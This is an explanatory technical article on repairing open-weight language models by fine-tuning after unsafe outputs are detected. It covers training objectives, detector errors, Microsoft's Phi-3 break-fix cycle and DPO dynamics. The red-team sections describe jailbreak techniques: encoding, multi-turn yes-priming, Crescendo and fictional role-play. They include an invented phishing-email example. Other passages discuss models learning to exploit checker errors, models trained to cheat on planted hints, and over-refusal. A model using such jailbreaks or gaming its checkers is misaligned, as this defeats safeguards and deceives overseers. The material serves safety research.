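# Fine-tuning open-weight language models after unsafe behaviour has been detected

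## How a detected failure becomes a training signal

Open-weight language models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, have parameters that anyone can download, run and train further. Like all language models, they sometimes produce text that a developer or user counts as unsafe, such as an insult, advice on committing a crime, or a dishonest answer to a test question. Once someone has noticed such text, a common way to make it rarer is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small amount of new data.

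A university group or a company running its own copy of an open-weight model can inspect the model's internals, repair it and publish the result, whereas the developer controls any repair to a model that runs only on its own servers. Open weights also make repairs to the model itself more important. Many developers use a separate program, called a filter, to block harmful requests and answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that such filters are trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. Any safeguard that travels with the model therefore has to be in the weights. Developers also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI could revert its April 2025 update of GPT-4o after outside testers found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm, but it has no way to revert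 downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b.

### The probability of an answer

The weights of a language model are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a marker that ends the answer.

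Write $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a user asks how to stop a neighbour's dog from barking, and the model sometimes answers "Poison it". If "Poison" has probability 0.10 as the first token, "it" has 0.60 after that, and the end marker has 0.50 after that, the whole answer has probability 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.03. About three in a hundred users who ask the question will get it. A better answer, "Tell its owner", might have token probabilities of 0.20, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.50, which multiply to 0.02. Training software uses logarithms because they turn long products into sums. The natural logarithms of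 the two answers' probabilities are −3.51 and −3.91.

"Lowering the probability of unsafe generations" now has an exact meaning. An unsafe generation is an output that a stated rule, judge or classifier counts as harmful or as misbehaviour. If $U(x)$ is the set of all such outputs for a prompt, the quantity to lower is

$$P_\theta(U \mid x) = \sum_{y \in U(x)} p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

averaged over the prompts that matter. "Poison it" is one member of the set. "Feed it rat bait" is another, and there are thousands more. Nobody can compute the sum for answers of ordinary length, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 2.5 billion answers of two tokens. People estimate it by sampling answers and counting how many get flagged. The probabilities of all answers add up to one, so whatever probability leaves $U$ has to go to other answers, and training methods differ a good deal in how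 much control they give over where it goes.

### What a detector supplies

A repair starts when a person or an automated system detects an unsafe output. The repairer turns that output into training data or a reward, uses an optimiser to update the weights, and then samples from the updated model to test it again.

How well a failure can be turned into training data depends on how well the repairer understands it. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint. They knew exactly what the failure looked like, so they could pair each hinted question with honest reasoning and the true answer, or give a reward of +1 for the true option and −1 for the planted one. They also built models that misbehaved across many kinds of prompts with no recognisable trigger. They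 could not write targeted corrections for these models, so they used general safety data instead.

The detector can be a person, such as a tester or a user who files a complaint, who supplies a prompt and a bad answer. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) stress in *Large Language Model Unlearning* that this material is much cheaper to collect than good answers, which somebody usually has to write.

Classifiers are models trained to label text, and their outputs vary. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) uses three public ones. Meta's Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe". Google's ShieldGemma outputs a probability of violation for each of four policies, and the benchmark treats an answer as flagged if any of them exceeds 0.5. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, labels refusal and harmfulness separately. The benchmark counts an answer as unsafe when at least two of the three classifiers flag it.

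A judge model is a general language model with a written rule in its prompt. It is easier to adapt than a classifier and can explain its verdict. However, *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) notes that changing only the judge's prompt can change the reported rate of harmful responses. A fall from 8% to 2% is therefore weak evidence of improvement if the judge's prompt changed between the two measurements.

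A reward model assigns a number to any answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to train one. People compare two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt $x$, and a network learns scores $r$ such that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

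A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to its next token. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes on 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and reached more than 91% accuracy on each of four models. Outsiders can build a probe like this only if they have the weights.

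People repairing a model convert one form of training signal into another. *RUBAS* (2026) describes a baseline that samples 12 answers to each prompt, scores them all, and pairs the best with the worst. Another of its baselines uses a classifier's verdict directly as a reward of 1 or −1, combined with a term for completing the task.

### Detector errors end up in the training data

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 safety classifiers on the outputs of four reasoning models. When judging final answers, the best-balanced classifier missed 10.60% of unsafe answers (its false negative rate) and wrongly flagged 14.76% of safe answers (its false positive rate).

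Those rates are worse than they look, because in ordinary use unsafe answers are rare. Take 1,000 answers to the dog question, 30 of them unsafe. A classifier with these error rates would catch about 27 of the 30 and would also flag about 143 harmless answers. Five in six of the flagged examples would be mistakes. (In the benchmark itself 45% of final answers are unsafe, so the effect hardly shows there. Many of its prompts are also attacks, and the classifier may do better on everyday conversation.)

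The effect of a classifier's mistake depends on the training method. If training makes flagged text less likely, a false positive makes a harmless answer less likely, and enough false positives teach the model over-refusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests. If training uses the classifier's output as a reward, an unsafe answer that the classifier misses is rewarded as if it were safe and becomes more likely.

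Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of reinforcement learning with imperfect automatic checkers, mostly in mathematics and code. In the simplest model, errors are random and multiply the learning signal by one minus the sum of the two error rates. For the classifier above, that is 1 − 0.106 − 0.148, or about 0.75, so learning would be slower but still go in the right direction. Errors with a pattern are more dangerous. If the model can learn to trigger a wrong approval, training can stall or collapse, sometimes even when such approvals were rare at the start. Safety classifiers do have patterned errors. On encoded requests, such as those in Base64, the same classifier's F1 score on final answers (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, out of 100) was 35, against 86 overall. This weakness depends on the prompt, which the model in training does not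 control. A similar weakness for some style of answer would be much worse, because the model could learn to use that style.

Preference pairs can also be wrong because the preferred answer is itself harmful. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used public dataset, annotators marked the safer of two answers, even when both were harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a check of this dataset and another, HH-RLHF, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. GPT-4o-mini labelled 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF safe. Only 10,931 of 92,840 pairs (11.8%) combined a safe preferred answer with an unsafe rejected one. These percentages are rough because GPT-4o-mini makes errors, but it would have to be wrong most of the time for errors alone to explain them.

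### Four training objectives

In the dog example, the flagged answer $y^-$ is "Poison it", with probability 0.03, and the corrected answer $y^+$ is "Tell its owner", with probability 0.02.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the corrected answer. It minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}),$$

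where $y^+_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. The loss starts at 3.91. The flagged answer does not appear in the formula at all, and it becomes rarer only because probabilities add up to one. If training raises "Tell" as a first token from 0.20 to 0.50, all other first tokens together drop from 0.80 to 0.50. If they shrink in proportion, "Poison" goes from 0.10 to about 0.06 and the whole flagged answer from 0.03 to about 0.019. In practice repairers mix the corrections with ordinary data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, says that a dataset in which about 5% of examples are refusals of toxic prompts is often enough for safe responses to about 95% of such prompts.

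Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both answers. It also needs a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model before the repair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

At the start both ratios equal one, the bracket is zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Each update pushes the log-probability of $y^+$ up and that of $y^-$ down, with larger steps on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Suppose "Tell its owner" doubles to 0.04 and "Poison it" halves to 0.015. With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.626. It falls to the same value if "Tell its owner" halves to 0.01 and "Poison it" drops to an eighth of its old probability. DPO constrains only the gap between the two answers, so both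 can lose probability to a third answer that nobody has checked. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, explains that some versions add an SFT term on the preferred answer for this reason.

*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that plausible but incorrect outputs are much more effective in training than other negative examples. This may not hold for harmful outputs, but if it does, a model's own flagged outputs should make better negative examples than crude ones from elsewhere.

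Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no written answer, only a detector that can score new outputs. The model answers each prompt several times, the detector gives each answer a reward $r$, and the update follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability fastest, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over sampled answers, and $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward. If "Poison it" gets a reward of −1 and every other answer gets +1, the average reward is 0.94. Subtracting this baseline gives the flagged answer a weight of −1.94 and each other answer a weight of +0.06. The update therefore makes the flagged answer much less likely when it is sampled, and makes any other sampled answer slightly more likely.

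*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans et al., 2025) points out that RL directly lowers the probability of a bad output only if the model samples it. GRPO, a popular RL algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. With groups of four, the bad answer "Poison it" appears in about 11% of groups. The other 89% have four identical rewards, so they provide no reward signal.

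A model rewarded only for safety can easily get the maximum reward by refusing everything, which makes it useless. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) warns of this problem and describes a reward that combines safety, helpfulness and a low refusal rate. The report covers a family of safety classifiers whose uses include supplying RL rewards. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. A moderation service's harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, determines the reward on harmful prompts, and a general reward model scores answers to harmless ones.

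Gradient ascent on bad outputs is the bluntest method. If $\ell$ is the ordinary SFT loss, but computed on the flagged answer, the update climbs it instead of descending:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \lambda\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta), \qquad \ell(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y^- \mid x),$$

with $\lambda$ as the step size. It needs nothing except the bad answer, and it gives no indication of what the model should produce instead. Nor does the loss have a ceiling. For "Poison it" it starts at 3.51 and can grow forever as the probability approaches zero.

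An experiment by Yao and colleagues on the small model OPT-1.3B shows why the set $U$ matters more than any single flagged text. After about 200 batches of gradient ascent, the loss on the harmful samples had passed 60, so those exact texts were extremely improbable, but the model still gave harmful answers to harmful prompts. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, and by then it was producing blank space, one of several side effects of lowering probability.

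### Limiting how far the model moves

All of these updates can damage parts of the model that worked. The standard safeguard in RL is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output distribution away from that of the reference model. The objective becomes

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

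The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows fastest when the new model assigns high probability to text that was unlikely under the reference model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

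In the toy example, deleting "Poison it" and spreading its 3% proportionally across the other answers gives a divergence of 0.03. Raising "Tell its owner" from 2% to 50% of answers, and shrinking the others proportionally, gives 1.27. The penalty is therefore small for a narrow repair and large for a wholesale change of style.

The optimal solution to the penalised problem, $p^*(y \mid x)$, is proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With a reward of −1 for the flagged answer and +1 for all others, this multiplies the odds of the flagged answer by $e^{-2/\beta}$. Its probability falls from 3% to 0.42% at $\beta = 1$ and to 0.06% at $\beta = 0.5$, but never reaches zero. The DPO loss comes from solving the same formula for $r$ and inserting the result into the preference model $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where the unknown constant of proportionality cancels. This is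 why $\beta$ and the reference model also appear in the DPO loss.

Plain SFT has no such term, and it can do a lot of damage to abilities it wasn't meant to change. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to follow route instructions that used directions such as north and east, and were then tested on instructions that used left and right. RL training raised per-step accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%.

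People repairing a model can also train fewer parameters by using low-rank adapters (LoRA). They freeze the original weight matrices and train pairs of much thinner matrices, whose products are added to the originals. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) credits LoRA with making adaptation more accessible.

### Judging a repair

Four questions separate a good repair from one that only looks good.

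1. How far did the target behaviour fall? The target behaviour is the specific unsafe behaviour that the repair should make rarer. The comparison needs the same prompts, the same sampling settings and the same detector before and after, and it needs enough samples. Zero flags in 300 independent answers are still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. A measured fall is called suppression here, because it does not show that the ability behind the behaviour has gone.

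2. Does the fall hold on held-out tests, meaning prompts or behaviours that played no part in the repair? A model can stop saying "Poison it" and still recommend rat bait. A second detector helps as well, since training against one classifier can produce answers that merely slip past that classifier.

3. What else changed? The usual checks cover general ability, fluency and over-refusal. Over-refusal deserves its own test because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score, and Lambert warns that the habit can be hard to remove from a model that has already been through heavy post-training.

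4. Does it last? He and colleagues test durability, which is how well suppression survives later training, in two ways. They fine-tune the repaired model on the data that caused the misbehaviour in the first place, and separately on 6,000 harmless reasoning examples. The harmless case matters for open weights in particular, because many people who download a model go on to fine-tune it for purposes of their own, with no intention of undoing anyone's repair.

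## Microsoft's Phi-3: repeated red-teaming and retraining

In April 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3, a family of small open-weight models: Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Phi-3-small (7 billion) and Phi-3-medium (14 billion). *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker et al., 2024) describes step by step how Microsoft made them safer before release, using what it calls a "break-fix" cycle. One team tries to get harmful output from the model, another team retrains it, and they repeat this several times.

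### The five stages

The training team first took public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, and had GPT-4 write new responses. This was a sensible precaution because many of HH-RLHF's "rejected" answers are harmless.

In the second stage, the team mixed the safety data with ordinary preference data and used the mixture for both SFT and DPO. In the third, it ran automated tests of safety and general quality on every version. It repeated these two stages with different data mixtures before picking a candidate for release.

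The candidate then went to Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks the company's AI products to find weaknesses. The red team worked independently of the training team and chose its own harm categories, which did not always match those in the training data. In the fifth stage, Microsoft listed the weaknesses found by the automated tests and the red team. The training team wrote new datasets to address them, as SFT examples or DPO pairs depending on which worked better, and the cycle started again.

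### Who the red team pretended to be

The testers played two kinds of user. The "low-skilled adversary" is a typical chatbot user who asks directly for harmful content. The "intermediate adversary" tries to get around the model's safeguards with tricks that anyone can find online.

The low-skilled and intermediate adversaries each had single-turn and multi-turn versions. In a single turn, the low-skilled adversary made a direct request in English. The intermediate adversary disguised the same request with an encoding such as Base64 or ROT-13 (which shifts each letter by 13 places), or wrapped it in a public jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. The multi-turn conversations lasted five or eight turns. GPT-4 played the low-skilled adversary, and human testers played the intermediate one. The testers either got the model to answer "yes" to a series of questions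 before making the harmful request, or used Crescendo, a strategy that starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates.

These techniques are simple, and the red team defends that choice. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple techniques often work as well as attacks computed from a model's gradients, and that real attackers are more likely to use the simple ones.

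*PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that made the testing manageable. The software encodes prompts, sends them to the model, stores the answers and passes them to a judge model with separate instructions for each kind of harm. The red team spent six weeks preparing prompts and testing candidate models across 15 harm categories, and checked the automatic scores by hand.

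### One vulnerability's route through the loop

Microsoft published no before-and-after data for any single vulnerability, so the following example is invented, but its attack and harm category are ones the red team used.

Suppose a tester asks Phi-3-mini for a phishing email and it refuses. The tester starts again and asks in turn whether the model can write business emails, make one sound urgent, and imitate a bank's style. The model answers yes each time. When the tester then asks for an urgent bank email that gets customers to reveal their passwords, the model writes it. PyRIT saves the conversation, the judge flags the last answer, and a person confirms the verdict.

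The conversation up to the last request becomes a training prompt, with the phishing email as its flagged answer, and someone writes a refusal as the corrected answer. Training on one conversation would probably teach the model little about others, so the team needs variants with other scams and opening questions. It also needs conversations that open the same way but end in an honest request, such as one for a reminder about an unpaid invoice. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse anything urgent that mentions a bank. The team adds the new data to the mixture and trains new candidates, and the red team attacks again.

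### How much a 75% fall shows

Haider and colleagues used the red team's prompts to test the models with and without the safety training. On average, the safety training cut the amount of harmful content by 75%. This is a relative reduction, so a category in which 40% of responses were harmful would drop to 10%. The absolute rates are higher than ordinary users would see, because the red team wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers.

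The red team's findings also guided the repair, so the 75% reduction may not extend to new prompts. Suppose that 40 of 100 red-team prompts produce harmful answers before the repair and 10 do afterwards. The model may have become better at recognising harmful requests in general, or it may have learned to refuse only those 30 prompts because the training data contained close relatives of them. A held-out test could distinguish between these explanations, which the 75% figure can't. If a second team that had no contact with the first wrote 100 new prompts of the same difficulty, it would get about 10 harmful answers in the first case and about 40 in the second. Phi-3 probably falls somewhere in between, but the published figure doesn't show where.

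The 75% figure also apparently comes from a comparison with models that had no safety training, so it includes the effect of the public safety data as well as that of the red team's findings. Haider and colleagues state that repeating the cycle mitigated many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning typically can. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the model after one round with the model after several.

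Microsoft's automated tests provide some evidence that does not depend on the red team's prompts. In one test, GPT-4 played an adversary trying to jailbreak the model and also graded the answers. Between 10.7% and 12.3% of the Phi-3 models' answers were at least slightly harmful, compared with 11.4% for Google's Gemma 7B, 13.0% for Meta's Llama-3-Instruct 8B and 15.6% for Mistral 7B. Phi-3 was therefore about as safe as Gemma and Llama-3 on this test. This evidence is limited, however, because the training team used these tests to choose between candidate models.

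### Over-refusal

Refusals tend to begin with the same few words. Training that makes a model more likely to produce those words after a harmful prompt can also make it more likely to produce them after a similar but harmless one.

XSTest, a public test by Paul Röttger and colleagues, measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), safe prompts that contain alarming words have unsafe counterparts, so a model has to work out what the user wants and can't react to vocabulary alone. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) gives the example of one user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, and another who asks how to kill a neighbour.

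Haider and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |

Models that refuse more unsafe prompts also tend to refuse more safe ones. Phi-2 and Mistral hardly refuse anything, while Gemma and Phi-3-small refuse nearly all the unsafe prompts and more than a fifth of the safe ones. Haider and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

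This trade-off varies between models, however. Llama-3-Instruct refused 163 of the 200 unsafe prompts, five more than Phi-3-medium, but only 6 of the 250 safe prompts, compared with 31 for Phi-3-medium and 58 for Phi-3-mini. Haider and colleagues say that Llama "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium, which understates a fivefold difference in over-refusal. Phi-3-medium also beat Phi-3-mini on both measures. Some feature of a model or its training, other than its overall caution, must therefore affect how well it separates safe prompts from unsafe ones.

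*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) tested several defences and found over-refusal consistently worse on XSTest than on 1,000 real user queries. These percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to rates in everyday use.

### What the red team could still break

In August 2024 Microsoft announced Phi-3.5-MoE, a larger model built to handle more languages. Fluent speakers tested it by hand in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. It usually refused direct requests for harmful content and resisted well-known jailbreaks in all four languages, although it sometimes refused in English when the request was in another language. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the Phi-3.5 models were post-trained only in English, so their refusals had transferred to the other languages surprisingly well.

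Testers still obtained sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages by drawing the model into a fictional role-play over several turns. The attack worked in English too, so missing translations can't fully explain its success.

Such weaknesses may grow with a model's abilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the larger Phi-3 models may have been easier to jailbreak because they were generally better at following users' instructions. They don't expect the break-fix cycle to guarantee safety. They cite theoretical work showing that if a model gives an output any probability above zero, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. They think the realistic aim is to make attacks harder, and that each fix may introduce new risks.

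### What later releases changed

Microsoft used the same cycle for its next models. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a two-week red-team exercise that found behaviour similar to Phi-3's, along with several risky behaviours that Microsoft addressed through further rounds of safety training. Microsoft called its approach to text safety for Phi-4-mini (2025) "almost identical" to the one for Phi-3. The main change was machine-translating the safety data into the other languages the model supports.

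The results improved. Phi-4-mini refused 93.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, compared with 75.0% for Phi-3-mini. It also refused fewer of the safe prompts, 20.8% compared with 23.2%. When Microsoft added known jailbreaks to its test prompts, 1.25% of Phi-4-mini's responses were harmful, compared with 7.5% for Phi-3.5-mini. Phi-4-mini's rate was higher without jailbreaks, at 3.75%. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* interprets this as a sign that the model recognises jailbreaks and becomes more cautious. If so, the 1.25% rate is weak evidence of how the model responds to jailbreaks it doesn't recognise. The red team also found that Phi-4-Multimodal, a related model that accepts speech and images, was still susceptible to persuasion and manipulated context.

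Other developers have started to train specifically against over-refusal. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a reward model on preference pairs in which the rejected answer to a safe prompt is a needless refusal. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the company added an explicit policy under which the model should, depending on the request, offer supportive resources such as a helpline, refuse with a brief explanation, or answer the harmless part and ignore the rest.

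The startup Reflection combined this idea with a break-fix loop for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that in each round Reflection trained a model, generated prompts to make it comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and added those that worked to the next round's data. Safety examples made up only 1.6% of the final SFT dataset for the model that specialised in safety.

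An RL stage followed, with a judge that rewarded refusing or redirecting harmful requests and answering harmless ones. For jailbreaks, the judge also received the undisguised request, which made it more accurate on encoded prompts. However, there were five harmful tasks for every harmless one, and the familiar trade-off returned. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, and answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5%. In the next stage, the released model learned from two specialist models, one trained for capabilities and one for safety. This partly reversed both changes, with refusals of harmful requests falling by 4.4% and answers to harmless requests rising by 9.9%.

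In an early experiment, Reflection increased the safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or the training recipe. Over-refusal fell by 48.7%, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%.

On Reflection's own conversational tests, the finished Beam model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, the highest rate among the open-weight models Reflection compared, and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. It did worst on grey-area requests that its policy permits, answering 70.8%. These tests concentrate on sensitive topics. On 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Beam refused 2.3%, and the other models refused between 1.7% and 4.3%. Reflection also used its conversational tests during development to find regressions and guide decisions, so the 88.9% is not a strict held-out result.

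Recent XSTest figures for smaller models also show progress on over-refusal. *ACTR* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B refuses 77.0% of unsafe prompts and 4.4% of safe ones, while Google's Gemma4-12B-it refuses 82.0% and 4.8%. Phi-3-mini and Phi-3-medium refused similar shares of unsafe prompts, but 23.2% and 12.4% of safe ones. In *ACTR*, safety training on selected neurons raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rate to 89.5% on unsafe prompts and only 6.4% on safe ones, whereas training on randomly chosen neurons raised the rates to 86.0% and 52.0%. The increase in over-refusal thus depends heavily on which parts of the model the training changes.

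Long conversations remain difficult. Reflection tested Beam as an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. Beam never complied when the test placed it at the point of taking a harmful action. When a simulated malicious user began with a legitimate task and then pressed for something harmful over as many as 15 turns, Beam complied 14.5% of the time. Rates for the other open-weight models ranged from 4.4% to 52.7%.

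## Toxic text and preference training: what changes in the outputs and the weights

Microsoft's published results for Phi-3 cover the models' answers, not what the training changed inside them. Those internal changes are easier to study with a narrower target, such as toxic text (insults, slurs and abuse). Classifiers can score it with little compute, researchers can generate thousands of matching toxic and harmless continuations, and even very small open-weight models produce plenty of it. Several groups have used toxic text to trace what DPO does to a model's weights. Their findings are easier to understand after seeing how the output probabilities change.

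### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "My boss is such a" and has only four possible next tokens: "good" with probability 0.70, "moron" with 0.20, "patient" with 0.08 and "generous" with 0.02. A detector flags "moron", and one gradient step lowers its log-probability. For simplicity, the step has size 1 and acts directly on the logits, the scores that go into the softmax.

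The derivative of $\log p_u$, the log-probability of the flagged token, is $1 - p_u$ with respect to its own logit and $-p_i$ with respect to the logit of any other token $i$. Moving against this gradient gives

$$z_u \leftarrow z_u - (1 - p_u), \qquad z_i \leftarrow z_i + p_i.$$

The logit of "moron" drops by 0.80. Every other logit rises by its token's probability, so "good" rises by 0.70, but "patient" by only 0.08 and "generous" by 0.02. The last column below shows what would happen if the other tokens shared the probability "moron" loses in proportion to their current probabilities.

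| Token | Before | After the step | Proportional sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.70 | 0.877 | 0.826 |
| moron (flagged) | 0.20 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| patient | 0.08 | 0.054 | 0.094 |
| generous | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.024 |

The probability of "moron" fell by 0.144, but that of "good" rose by 0.177. The extra 0.033 came from "patient" and "generous", which each lost about a third of their probability although nobody had flagged them. The softmax divides by a new total, so here a token gains probability only if its logit rose by more than 0.47. Since each logit rises by the token's own probability, only a token that already had a probability above 0.47 could gain.

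That does little damage when the likeliest token is a good one. If "idiot" replaces "good" in the example and the numbers stay the same, the probability of "moron" still falls from 0.20 to 0.056, but the probability of an insult rises from 0.90 to 0.93. Anyone counting only "moron" would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

The outcome also depends on how likely the flagged token was. If the detector flags the 0.70 token, one step lowers it to 0.60 and the other three all rise. If it flags the 0.02 token, that token falls to 0.004, the 0.70 token rises to 0.81, and the other two fall from 0.20 to 0.14 and from 0.08 to 0.05. This second step takes less than two percentage points of probability from the unsafe token and nine from two acceptable ones.

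Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove for logistic regression, a very simple model with a softmax output, that a negative step always lowers the probability of the flagged label and raises that of the most likely other label. They also argue that DPO is especially prone to the effect, because its datasets usually contain answers that people or other models wrote in advance and that the model in training would rarely produce. The rejected answers therefore often have a low probability, like the 0.02 token.

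To check this in real models, they trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs. During training they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred answers, the rejected answers and ChatGPT's rephrasings of both. Under DPO, all of these fell, but the gap between preferred and rejected answers kept growing, so the loss looked normal. The average log-probability of the model's own top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers more slowly, from −130 to −90.

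Ren and Sutherland suggest that DPO-trained models tend to repeat phrases because training puts ever more probability on their top choices. The blank space that OPT-1.3B produced after long gradient ascent may be an extreme case of the same effect.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer rare. ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the standard model's in 69% of comparisons after four passes of DPO, and Claude did in 60%. The remedy is awkward for toxic text because it starts by teaching the model that text. Ren and Sutherland also justify it on the grounds that rejected answers in ordinary preference data are often decent, which isn't true of slurs. The squeezing effect is another reason to use the model's own flagged outputs as the rejected answers.

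### When the preferred answer loses too

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability while the DPO loss improves. The displacement is benign if the probability goes to answers about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Razin and colleagues found this in about the simplest setting possible. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and the model answered with a single token. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never"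 gained. Training Llama to prefer "Yes" to "No" also lowered the probability of "Yes", from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

The explanation lies in how a model computes its logits. It summarises the text so far in a hidden vector $h$, and the logit of token $z$ is the inner product of $h$ with a vector $W_z$ that belongs to that token. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, so the logit of any token changes in proportion to

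$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-} \rangle.$$

Take made-up vectors in two dimensions, where the first number measures how negative a word is: "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (4, −1) and "Yes" is (−3, 1). The direction of the step is (3, 1) − (4, −1) = (−1, 2). Along it, "Never" loses 6, "No" loses 1 and "Yes" gains 5. DPO got the wider gap it asked for, but most of what "No" and "Never" have in common cancelled out of the step, and what remained pointed towards "Yes". (Real training also adjusts the token vectors, which helps "No" a little.)

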